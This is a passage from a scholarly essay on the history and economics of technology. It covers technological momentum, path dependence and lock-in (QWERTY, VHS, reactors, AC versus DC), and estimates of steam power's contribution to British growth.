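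In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), which drew on many interviews with guidance engineers, MacKenzie asked who had paid for accurate missiles and why. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT had promoted ever more precise gyroscopes since the 1940s. The Air Force became its best customer because it wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their concrete silos, which requires a near-direct hit. It also wanted a mission the Navy could not perform. The Navy had designed its first submarine missile, Polaris, to threaten cities, which it could do with an error of a mile or two.

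Larger warheads were another way to destroy a silo. Analysts measured a warhead's effectiveness against such targets as *Y*^(2/3) / *CEP*², where *Y* is its yield and *CEP* its circular error probable. Halving the error quadruples this figure, as does multiplying the yield by eight. Soviet designers, whose guidance was less accurate, relied more on large warheads.

MacKenzie's best evidence comes from airliners, whose navigation systems were closely related to the military's. By about 1970 these systems drifted by around a nautical mile for each hour of flight, which was accurate enough for the airlines. They wanted equipment that was cheaper and broke down less often, so manufacturers worked on that, and accuracy stopped improving much. Military systems relied on the same physics and many of the same firms, but their accuracy kept improving rapidly because the military wanted it to.

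MacKenzie concluded that a technological trend is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. People expect the next generation of a technology to be better, so they invest in making it better, as chipmakers did with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If they lost interest, the trend would stop. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi later argued that people could even lose the skill to build nuclear weapons.

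One objection to MacKenzie's account is that rivalry left the superpowers little choice. The Navy eventually wanted accuracy, and its Trident II missile of 1990 was about as accurate as the MX. Soviet missiles also improved greatly. His account can accommodate this, because rivalry is a social cause. But it makes his conclusion less reassuring for anyone who hopes to steer a technology, since an organisation may follow a trend it dislikes for fear of a competitor. The airlines could stop seeking greater accuracy because no rival airline gained anything from it.

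### Moses's bridges

Winner was more interested in what designs do to people than in where they come from, which Noble and MacKenzie had explained. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) he argued that people can use a design to settle a dispute or to put some group at a disadvantage. He also argued that a few technologies require a particular kind of authority, or at least strongly favour it. His clearest example was the atomic bomb, because no state would want to keep one without a strict chain of command.

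Winner's most famous example of a deliberately political design was the low bridges over Robert Moses's parkways on Long Island. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were about twelve feet tall. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, which relied partly on the memories of one of Moses's aides. According to Caro, Moses built the bridges low to keep buses off the parkways and so keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who rarely owned cars, away from his new park at Jones Beach.

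The German sociologist Bernward Joerges answered Winner in "Do Politics Have Artefacts?" (1999). Joerges pointed out that rules already barred buses and lorries from the parkways, as they did on similar roads elsewhere in the United States, so Moses did not need low bridges to exclude them. Higher bridges would have cost more and spoiled the look of a scenic road. People without cars could also reach the beach by other routes. Joerges thought the story had survived because it made a good parable.

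He later added that his own version could be told differently, and that Moses's intentions mattered little to his argument. His main point was that a low bridge's power to exclude buses depends on laws and on who runs the bus services, because these affect whether buses would otherwise use the road.

In 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella found that bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway were about a foot lower on average than those on two similar parkways north of the city. That makes Caro's story more plausible, though it cannot show what Moses was thinking. The rule against buses remains the simpler explanation of who could use the road, but bridges are harder to change than a rule because raising them takes money and years.

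Winner had better evidence from a Chicago factory that made harvesting machines, where cost and quality did not decide the choice of equipment. In the 1880s the younger Cyrus McCormick installed new moulding machines there at a cost of about $500,000. They made worse castings than the skilled moulders did, and at a higher cost. McCormick dropped them after three years, by which time he had broken the moulders' union.

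### What the constructivists left out

In 1993 Winner attacked SCOT in the essay "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". "Black box" was the constructivists' name for a technology that people use without thinking about its inner workings. Winner agreed that scholars should study those workings, but thought Pinch, Bijker and their colleagues had learned little that mattered by doing so.

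His first complaint was that the constructivists stopped too early. They explained how a design won but not what it then did to people's work and towns, which is why most people care about technology. He also objected that a researcher who lists the groups involved in a design will miss people who had no say in it, perhaps because they were too poor or weak to be heard, even though the machine changed their lives. Finally, he thought the constructivists avoided judging whether any of the competing designs was better for people.

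The complaint about missing groups is the most serious. Pinch and Bijker included women cyclists, but women had money to spend, and makers were already designing machines for them. The method works well for groups that left letters and advertisements behind, but badly for people whom nobody consulted. Klein and Kleinman's *The Social Construction of Technology* similarly criticised SCOT for explaining designs mainly through the actions of groups. *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* lists them and Winner among several critics who thought SCOT neglected class, institutions and political systems.

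Bijker replied in 1995 with the idea of a "technological frame", the shared goals, theories and habits that guide how a group approaches a device. This helps explain why some solutions never occur to people. It is less useful for explaining power, since two groups can have equally clear frames but very unequal resources.

Bijker's study of fluorescent lighting came closer to answering Winner. It appeared in Bijker and Law's (1992) edited collection, in the part on whether technologies have trajectories. When American lamp makers introduced fluorescent tubes in 1938, electricity companies worried that customers would use less power, because the tubes gave much more light for the same current. After negotiations, the two industries promoted a brighter lamp instead of one that mainly saved electricity. Householders, who would have benefited from lower bills, had no part in these talks. Bijker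 described this, so SCOT can deal with exclusion when a researcher looks for it.

In 1996 Pinch and the historian Ronald Kline addressed the complaint about consequences by studying cars in the rural United States. Some farmers at first dug up roads to keep the "devil wagon" out. Others jacked up the back axle and ran a belt from the wheel to drive washing machines and corn shellers. Accessory makers sold kits for this until tractors and electric motors made them unnecessary. The car changed farm life, and farmers found new uses for it, so a study that ended with the choice of design would have missed most of what happened.

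### Technological momentum

Thomas Hughes combined these views. He agreed that people shape technologies, but thought this becomes much harder once a system has grown large, an effect he called technological momentum. He developed the idea most fully for electric power in *Networks of Power* (1983), which compares Chicago, Berlin and London between 1880 and 1930.

Engineers in all three cities faced the same physics. Edison's direct-current stations could serve customers only within about a mile, because the wires wasted too much energy over longer distances. To deliver power *P* at voltage *V*, a wire of resistance *R* carries a current of *P*/*V* and loses *P*²*R*/*V*². Raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the loss to a hundredth. But high voltage is dangerous in a house, and at the time engineers could raise and lower voltage cheaply only with alternating current, using transformers.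 Hughes called a lagging part that holds back a whole system a "reverse salient", a military term for a section of a front line that has fallen behind. Inventors concentrated on such parts, and by the 1890s several had arrived at similar alternating-current systems.

The power companies all faced the same economics too. A power station costs nearly as much to own when it is idle as when it is busy. A company that has 100 megawatts of generators and supplies 20 on average has a load factor of 20 per cent. Raising that to 40 per cent halves the equipment cost per unit sold. Samuel Insull raised the load factor in Chicago by selling cheap daytime power to streetcar companies, whose demand filled the hours when few people needed lights.

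The cities nevertheless built very different systems. Insull's company became a private monopoly under state regulation. Berlin gave a concession to one firm, took a share of its revenue and bought it out in 1915. In London, local authorities guarded their independence and Parliament was reluctant to create a monopoly. In the 1910s London still had about 65 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies. Hughes thought London's engineers were no less able than those elsewhere, but they worked under different laws.

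This is some of the best evidence for social shaping, because the technology was nearly the same in each place and historians can see what politics added. But it also limits the claim, since all three cities got central stations and alternating current, and London's arrangements left it with small, inefficient plants and expensive power.

By the 1920s these systems had momentum. Companies had borrowed heavily to build them, universities trained engineers to run them, and regulators had written rules around them. All these groups had reasons to keep the systems growing in the same direction. Hughes had first used the idea in 1969 to explain why I.G. Farben went on from ammonia to synthetic petrol. He cited the government's demand for fuel, but also the firm's desire to use the people and equipment it already had.

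Another of his examples was a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which the US government began building during the First World War to power factories making nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, and politicians argued for more than a decade about what to do with it. In 1933 it became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body that supplied electricity to the region. Nobody had planned this in 1918, but the government needed a use for the very large dam it had built.

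Hughes did not think that any system became fully independent of the people running it. People can overcome a system's momentum, but it takes a great deal of money or a crisis. The idea's weakness is that momentum has no unit, so historians can't calculate it in advance. They usually decide that a system had momentum after seeing that people failed to change it.

Britain's electricity supply shows how hard it is to judge momentum in advance. Local suppliers resisted mergers for decades, which looks like momentum in favour of small systems. Then in 1926 Parliament created a Central Electricity Board, which built a national grid within about eight years. Engineers in north-east England had to convert the region's supply from 40 cycles a second to 50, along with the motors that ran on it. But most local suppliers kept their customers until the government nationalised the industry in 1948.

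## 1985 onward: whether early accidents lock a technology in

In the 1980s the economists Brian Arthur and Paul David gave a more exact account of an effect much like Hughes's momentum. Many technologies improve as more people use them, because makers learn from experience and users can share skills and parts. An early lead, even one that began by chance, can then grow until nobody has a reason to choose anything else.

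Economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, including accidental ones. Path dependence can end in lock-in, where a technology stays dominant, whatever its merits, because switching away costs too much. Few economists deny that path dependence happens, but they disagree about how often it leaves people with something worse than they could have had.

### Arthur's model

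*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and no rule says which side of the road to use. Drivers choose as they like, but once one side gets ahead by chance, everyone has a strong reason to join it. An economist who knew every driver's preferences still could not predict the winning side, which might depend on a dog running into the road. According to the Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years. The *Economic Journal* then published a version titled *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), which became one of the most cited articles in economics.

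In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to be type R or type S. R-buyers naturally prefer A and S-buyers prefer B, but both types also gain from every earlier purchase of the technology they choose. An R-buyer gets *a* + *r* × *n*ᴀ from A and *b* + *r* × *n*ʙ from B, where *n*ᴀ and *n*ʙ are the numbers of people who have already bought each one. The formula for S-buyers has the same form with different values. The table uses made-up numbers, and each earlier buyer adds one point.

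| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-buyer | 10 + *n*ᴀ | 6 + *n*ʙ |
| S-buyer | 5 + *n*ᴀ | 7 + *n*ʙ |

An R-buyer chooses B when 6 + *n*ʙ is greater than 10 + *n*ᴀ, that is, when B is more than 4 buyers ahead. In general, R-buyers switch to B when its lead exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*, their natural preference for A divided by the value each earlier buyer adds. Similarly, S-buyers switch to A when it is more than 2 ahead. Once A leads by 3, every later buyer chooses A, and each sale adds to the lead. The same happens with B once it leads by 5.

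Until one of those points, A's lead goes up by one with each R-buyer and down by one with each S-buyer. The two kinds of buyer are equally likely to come next, so the lead averages zero over many repeated histories. If *p* is the chance that A wins, then 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 0, and *p* is 5/8. The lead reaches one of those points after only 15 buyers on average.

The order in which buyers arrive can determine how many choose each technology. Suppose there are five R-buyers and five S-buyers. If the first three to arrive are R-buyers, all ten buy A. If the five S-buyers come first, all ten buy B. If the two kinds alternate, each technology gets five buyers.

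If all ten people buy A, their total payoff is 120, compared with 110 if they all buy B. A is therefore better for the group, yet over many repeated histories it loses three times in eight, even though every buyer chooses sensibly. A government could prevent this with a small subsidy if it acted early, because the subsidy needed to change a buyer's choice grows with the leading technology's lead. When A leads by 3, for example, an S-buyer gets 8 from A and 7 from B, so a subsidy of a little over one point would bring that buyer back to B. When A leads by 40, the same buyer needs more than 38 points.

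These results depend on payoffs rising with use. If payoffs stay constant, R-buyers always buy A, S-buyers always buy B, and the market splits about evenly. If payoffs fall with use, as they do for hydroelectric power once engineers have dammed the best sites, buyers move towards whichever technology is behind and both survive. Both can also survive if the gains from use eventually run out.

Arthur also made two simplifying assumptions that critics later attacked. He assumed that buyers can neither wait for a technology to improve nor gain from later purchases. He also assumed that nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut the price to win early customers.

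### David's story of the keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout. David (1985) told its story in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* to persuade economists that they needed history. He had earlier argued that Fogel's estimate of the social saving from railroads understated their value.

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, and two friends applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In their machine, pressing a key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see the print. If two typebars jammed, the machine went on printing the same letter, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. Sholes spent about six years rearranging the keys to make the bars clash less often. In 1873 the gunmaker Remington took over manufacture, and its mechanics made the final changes. They put R in the top row, which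 let salesmen impress customers by typing TYPE WRITER using only that row.

Few people bought the QWERTY typewriter at first, since it cost $125 and appeared during a depression. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers had also found ways to avoid jamming, including a rotating sleeve that carried all the letters. Some sold a keyboard called the Ideal, whose main row held the ten letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell more than 70 per cent of English words.

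In David's account, touch typing saved QWERTY. Teachers developed the method in the late 1880s for Remington's keyboard, and it relied on typists memorizing the layout. Firms wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most firms had, so each choice of QWERTY made the next one more likely.

Manufacturers could also change their keys cheaply, whereas typists had to retrain, so manufacturers adapted to typists. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option. By then, better engineering was removing the original reason for the layout.

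David concluded that competition had led the industry to settle too early on "the wrong system". His evidence that it was wrong came mainly from the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932 and which puts the most common letters in the middle row. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

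### What the typing trials found

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) re-examined the Navy's report. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak machines improved from 32 to 56 words a minute after an average of 83 hours. Eighteen others who took further training on QWERTY improved only from 29 to 37 after 158 hours.

The Navy's comparison of Dvorak and QWERTY typists was poor. The report did not explain how the Navy had chosen either group. It measured the Dvorak typists' progress from their first test to their last, but for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid some of their improvement. Dvorak was serving in the Navy at the time as its leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and Liebowitz and Margolis suspected that he was involved in the study.

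Liebowitz and Margolis preferred a 1956 trial that Earle Strong ran for the US government. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed on a Dvorak keyboard. When they continued training alongside matched QWERTY typists, the QWERTY group improved faster. Dvorak's supporters accused Strong of bias, so his results are also disputed. Ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cited put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent, far below the 20 to 40 per cent in the Apple advertisement that David quoted.

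The size of Dvorak's speed advantage matters because retraining takes time. Strong's typists spent at least 100 hours recovering their old speed. If Dvorak is 40 per cent faster, a typist makes up that time in roughly 250 hours, or six weeks of full-time typing. If it is 5 per cent faster, making up the time takes roughly 2,000 hours, or about a year.

A 1999 article in *The Economist*, which the Independent Institute reprinted, argued that QWERTY is efficient because retraining is costly. But that cost only justifies keeping QWERTY for people who already know it. People who have never typed must learn some layout, and a better one would give them a gain of a few per cent for life. This supports a weaker version of David's argument, that QWERTY is probably slightly worse than the best alternative and beginners learn it because everyone else has.

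Historians have also questioned whether QWERTY was an accident. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, found that the layout was about as close to solving the jamming problem as Sholes and his colleagues could have got in 1873. Koichi and Motoko Yasuoka, writing in the same year, doubted that jamming was the reason for the layout, and thought it owed more to telegraph operators who typed out messages as they arrived in Morse code. They pointed out that E and R sit side by side although English uses them together very often. This evidence is not decisive, because neighbouring keys did not have to move neighbouring typebars. If Kay is right, QWERTY won partly on merit, although the problem it solved soon disappeared.

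In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested for lock-in in the laboratory by having people choose repeatedly between competing products. No group stayed with the worse one. They concluded that the danger of lock-in lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets, as quoted in Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). Their result is good evidence that people can coordinate on a better option when they can see it and switch easily, but it is weaker evidence about typing, because a laboratory session cannot reproduce years of habit.

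### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis had a more general complaint. In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), they agreed that the past influences the future but objected to what they called the "juicy version", in which markets lock people into bad choices. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, had already sorted such claims into three degrees:

- First-degree path dependence means that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life.
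- Second-degree path dependence means that the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this when they made it.
- Third-degree path dependence means that people knew, or could have known, of a better choice that they could feasibly have made, and still did not make it.

Only third-degree path dependence shows that a market failed. Liebowitz and Margolis thought writers often proved one of the weaker degrees and then claimed the strongest.

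Liebowitz and Margolis also thought Arthur's model made third-degree path dependence, an avoidable lock-in to a worse technology, seem to happen too easily. In one of his examples, the first buyer gets 10 from A and 4 from B, so everyone chooses A, although B would be better for all once more than thirty people used it. If buyers know this and expect a large market, they may choose B from the start. If they don't know but the owner of B does, the owner can sell cheaply to the first buyers and recover the money later. This second solution works best for patented products and does little for keyboards, because nobody can profit from promoting a layout once its patent expires.

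Their main example was home video recorders. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its rival, VHS, used a larger cassette that held more tape, so it could record for longer at the same picture quality. RCA wanted a machine that could record a whole football game, and in 1977 it launched a VHS machine that ran for four hours, while Betamax ran for two. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. Buyers preferred longer recordings to smaller cassettes, and Betamax lost despite its early lead, though many people remember the contest as a victory for the worse format.

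David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, mostly answered a third critic, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, who had asked why a company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to switch keyboards. David thought the question was circular, because if economists assume that firms always correct costly mistakes, no surviving mistake can count as costly. The most profitable choice for one firm, given what the others are doing, may also differ from what would be best for everyone.

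David then set out what someone claiming path dependence has to show. Several workable paths must once have existed, each stable enough that people who took it would not soon have drifted back to a common one. The choice among them must also have been either an unintended result of many people's decisions or made by someone who gave little weight to the consequences that matter to us now. Anyone who also claims that the market failed must show that the feedback prevented prices from guiding people to the best path.

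He also asked why only his side had to measure the loss, when his critics had not shown that it was small. The question is logically fair, but it does little to support the keyboard example, because the ergonomic studies had measured the loss and it was small. The economist Peter Lewin reviewed both sides in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (2001), by which time the dispute was partly about how far governments should regulate companies such as Microsoft.

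### Submarines and light-water reactors

The economist Robin Cowan studied a more expensive case in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium, and a coolant to carry the heat away. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Ordinary water absorbs many neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched to contain more of the easily split kind of uranium than natural ore does. Graphite and heavy water absorb fewer, so reactors that use them can run on natural uranium. In the early 1950s engineers disagreed about which design would produce the cheapest electricity.

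Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, needed a compact, reliable reactor for submarines. The *Nautilus* first went to sea under nuclear power in 1955 with a light-water reactor. A second submarine, the *Seawolf*, used liquid sodium as a coolant, which leaked, and the Navy replaced its reactor.

In 1953 the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, partly to show that nuclear energy had peaceful uses. It gave the job to Rickover and the manufacturer Westinghouse, who adapted a light-water design meant for an aircraft carrier. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The United States also had enrichment plants built for weapons. Di Nucci (2019) also traces the growth of the nuclear industry to know-how that passed from military establishments to civilian agencies.

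From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse offered American power companies complete light-water plants at fixed prices. The two manufacturers lost a great deal of money on these plants but won orders and experience. The United States helped European countries buy the same design and supplied enriched fuel on good terms. France gave up its own gas-cooled graphite reactors in 1969. Today about four in five of the world's power reactors use light water.

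Arthur's model covers this case well if we change the order in which buyers arrive. He suggested treating such histories as a run of R-buyers followed by an endless line of S-buyers. The Navy was the R-buyer, with good reasons for its choice, and the power companies were the S-buyers, arriving after light water already had a lead. The case also fits David's definition of a historical accident, because Rickover chose carefully but was not looking for the cheapest way to supply cities with electricity.

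Cowan added a reason that Arthur had left out. Engineers learn from each nuclear plant how to build the next one better, and each plant also reduces uncertainty about how well the design works. By the late 1960s a power company knew roughly what a light-water plant would do. A rival design might have been better, but a company that tested it would have borne all the risk, while others would have shared in the knowledge.

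There is a strong case for path dependence here, but not for the claim that the world chose badly. Nobody can know how graphite or heavy-water reactors would have performed after equal spending, and the same gap weakened the story of the gas refrigerator. Britain continued with gas-cooled reactors, with poor results. Work on one of them, Dungeness B, began in 1965, but it did not supply power until 1983. Canada did better with heavy-water reactors, which it still runs and has exported to several countries. A country willing to pay for its own programme could therefore avoid the lock-in. In several countries the public later turned against nuclear power of every design.

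### How alternating current overtook direct current

A technology can lose an early lead, as Edison's direct-current system did. It had a four-year start over its main American rival, George Westinghouse's alternating-current system, and about 120 central stations were using it by the end of 1887. Westinghouse had opened his first commercial station only in late 1886, but a year later he had nearly 70 built or under construction.

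Edison's side tried to protect its lead by arguing that alternating current was too dangerous. An electrician named Harold Brown killed dogs with it at public demonstrations in 1888, and New York State used a Westinghouse generator for the first electric chair in 1890. None of this stopped the shift to alternating current. In 1892 Edison's company merged with Thomson-Houston, which made alternating-current equipment, to form General Electric, which sold both kinds. The company harnessing Niagara Falls chose alternating current in 1893, and in 1896 it began sending power to Buffalo, more than 20 miles away.

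Direct current lost despite having the kind of lead that helps a technology win in Arthur's model. One reason is that the benefits of its lead were mostly local, since each station reached only about a mile. A hundred stations in city centres did little for places without one, which included most of the country, and the early buyers were a tiny part of the eventual market.

Households also had little to relearn because the same lamp worked on either current, whereas a typist had practiced for months on one layout. Motors were a bigger obstacle to alternating current until Nikola Tesla and others developed good ones for it in the late 1880s.

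Companies could also keep the direct-current networks they had built. In the 1890s they began to install rotary converters, which turned alternating current into direct current. A distant power station could then send alternating current over long lines to an old network in a city centre, which went on supplying direct current to its customers. David and Julie Ann Bunn called such devices "gateway technologies" in a 1988 article, and argued that they made the change to alternating current much easier. New York's power company did not shut off its last direct-current customers until 2007.

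Direct current regained some of the work it had lost to alternating current once engineers could convert it at high voltages, which made it the better choice for very long lines and undersea cables. One of the first such links connected the island of Gotland to the Swedish mainland in 1954. A lock-in can therefore weaken when someone builds a cheap converter, as well as when a much better rival appears. Software comes close to being such a converter for keyboards, since almost any computer can now switch to the Dvorak layout for free, but it can't convert typists' habits, and few people use Dvorak.

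### How much could have been different

These cases are about choices between known rivals. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy asked more broadly whether a world with a different past would have ended up with different kinds of technology. He borrowed a thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Gould expected a radically different result each time.

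The argument for contingency starts with the number of things people could make. Ogburn counted pairs of existing elements, but inventions can combine any number of them. With 300 components there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even a keyboard with 40 keys has about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible layouts, and typewriter makers sold only a few. People can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and Clancy thinks their search has been haphazard. A few of the options they find gain an early lead, often by accident, and the lead then reinforces itself, as in Arthur's model.

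Clancy thinks it goes too far to conclude from this that a second run of history might produce machines we would not recognise, because most combinations are useless. If only a few kinds of solution work, searchers who start in different places may find the same ones. The separate evolution of wings in birds, bats and insects gives this some support. The regularities of nature are also the same for everyone, so people could come to electromagnetism through magnets, lightning or frogs' legs and would still find the same laws.

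Inventors can also search more cleverly than evolution does, because they can rule out thousands of designs on paper and copy good ideas from distant fields, while a species has to survive at every step. Models of combinatorial innovation suggest how much this could matter. In Martin Weitzman's 1998 model, which Clancy's *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains, researchers make new ideas by pairing old ones, and the number of possible pairs soon grows far beyond what they have the resources to try. Charles Jones later showed that progress can stay steady even if better technologies become extremely rare, provided that people can survey the whole growing set of combinations. If people can search that widely, their starting point matters less.

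Clancy concludes that path dependence is probably strong but limited. In his view, policy and accident can greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies, but the main paradigms tend to appear eventually. The cases above mostly fit this view. It is easy to imagine an industrial world with a different keyboard or a mixture of reactor types, but hard to imagine one without typing machines or electric power grids.

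But his conclusion is hard to test, because people usually decide in hindsight what counts as a paradigm. If another type of reactor had turned out much cheaper, countries might have burned far less coal, even though the type of reactor looks like a detail of nuclear power. "Eventually" can also mean a very long time, as it did for the cart in ancient Mexico.

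## 1978 onward: what steam and electricity did to measured growth

A working technology can take generations to affect growth much. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine could drain a mine in 1712, and James Watt patented a far more fuel-efficient one in 1769, but steam added little to British output per worker before 1830. Electric motors reached American factories in 1883 but did little for productivity there until the 1920s. Economists call both general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy and prompt further inventions. From the late 1970s, economic historians tried to measure how much each had added to growth. Around the same time, others found that the Industrial Revolution had been slower than people thought.

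### From a burst to a slow acceleration

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first long series of British national output in *British Economic Growth* (1962). Their series shows growth speeding up sharply after 1780. This fitted the schoolboy's definition of the Industrial Revolution that the historian T. S. Ashton liked to repeat, "a wave of gadgets" sweeping over England. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley recalculated the figures and found much slower growth. The table compares Deane and Cole's annual growth rates, in per cent, with those Crafts published in 1985.

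| Period | Total output, Deane and Cole | Total output, Crafts | Output per person, Deane and Cole | Output per person, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–80 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1780–1801 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1801–31 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Deane and Cole estimated that Britain's output per person doubled between 1780 and 1831, while Crafts estimated that it rose by about a quarter. Because Britain's output in 1831 is fairly well known, slower growth also means that the country was already richer in 1780 than Deane and Cole believed.

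Part of the difference comes from prices. To turn the value of output into quantities, Deane and Cole had to allow for changing prices, and Crafts thought the price index they used for the years after 1801 fell too fast. Harley's main correction concerned cotton, which he argued in 1982 had been given too much weight in older indexes. Suppose cotton output rises twentyfold while the rest of industry grows by half. If cotton starts as 3 per cent of industry, total industrial output roughly doubles. If a statistician mistakenly gives cotton a weight of 10 per cent, calculated output more than triples.

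Crafts also worked out how much of the growth came from better methods. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, uses a standard formula:

output growth = 0.4 × capital growth + 0.6 × labour growth + productivity growth

The weights are roughly the shares of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. Any growth left after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour counts as productivity growth. From 1780 to 1831 output grew 1.7 per cent a year. Capital accounted for 0.6 points of this and labour for 0.8, leaving 0.3 for productivity. From 1831 to 1873 productivity growth was 0.75 per cent a year. In an earlier estimate by Charles Feinstein, it jumped to 1.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830 and then fell back.

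### Replies to the slow view

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in "Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution" (1992) that national averages hid regional changes. Industry grew rapidly in Lancashire and west Yorkshire while it declined in other counties. Berg and Hudson also thought the statistics missed many small trades and much of the work done by women and children. Crafts and Harley had divided the economy into a few modern industries and a large traditional sector, but they pointed out that workshops making buttons or pottery also adopted new tools and products.

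They were right that an average can hide a revolution in one region, though Crafts and Harley never denied this. Their objection about unrecorded workers is less useful, because if more women and children worked for pay than the statistics record, the measured output took more labour to produce and productivity grew even more slowly.

In "Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution" (1997), Peter Temin tested whether Britain's small trades had improved along with its leading industries. If only cotton, iron and a few other industries had improved, Britain should have specialised in them and imported its other manufactures, which would have been relatively cheap abroad. Temin found that Britain kept exporting many other goods, including hardware, pottery and clothing, in the first half of the nineteenth century, and concluded that many industries had become more efficient.

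Harley and Crafts answered in 2000 with a model of the British economy in which a growing population on a fixed amount of land had to import food and pay for it with exports. Britain therefore exported these other goods in the model even if their makers had barely improved their methods. This result weakens Temin's test but does not show that the small trades failed to improve. Temin and his critics disagreed mostly about how many industries shared in the growth, and much less about the national total.

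The newest estimates, from Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), go back much further, covering England from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity over that period because repeated plagues killed many people, leaving survivors with more land each and raising their wages even when farming methods stayed the same. After allowing for this, Bouscasse and colleagues found no productivity growth before 1600, about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

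At those rates productivity rose by about half over the two centuries before 1800, then by more than a quarter in fifty years. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land, which had limited how much a growing population could produce. The exact rates are uncertain, and their 2023 draft gave 3 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1760 and 6 per cent after 1770. But both versions have growth starting in 1600, well before any factory and almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some economists credit with making growth possible.

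### How little steam there was in 1800

In *Steam Power and British Industrialization to 1860* (1978), Nick von Tunzelmann measured steam's economic contribution using the social saving, Fogel's measure of the extra cost of doing the same work without a technology. He estimated that replacing every steam engine in 1800 with other sources of power would have cost Britain about 0.2 per cent of its national income, or one or two months' growth at the rates of the time. Replacing only Watt's engines with Newcomen engines would have cost about half that.

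The saving was small mainly because Britain had few engines. Crafts gives these figures for power in use and for the yearly cost of one steam horsepower in a typical Lancashire textile mill. The 1760 cost is for an engine at a mine, and the last cost is for 1910.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
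| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 |

Steam power did not match water power until around 1830, more than sixty years after Watt's patent. Early engines burned a lot of coal, about 30 pounds per horsepower-hour for a Newcomen engine and about 12.5 for a Watt engine. High-pressure engines cut this to about 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century, and the best engines needed only 2 by the early twentieth. High pressure required stronger boilers, and it paid in textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. In 1870 mines and cotton mills still had almost half of all steam power, and farms had hardly any.

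Crafts then estimated how much steam added to the yearly growth of output per worker, both by giving workers more power to use and by making each unit of power cheaper to supply. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the real yearly cost of a horsepower fell by £3.90. Across 9.66 million horsepower, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of national output. Spread over forty years, the saving added about 0.05 percentage points to yearly growth. Steam power per worker grew 3.9 per cent a year, and income from steam engines was about 2.2 per cent of national income. Multiplying these figures gives another 0.09 points, for a total of 0.14.

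| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

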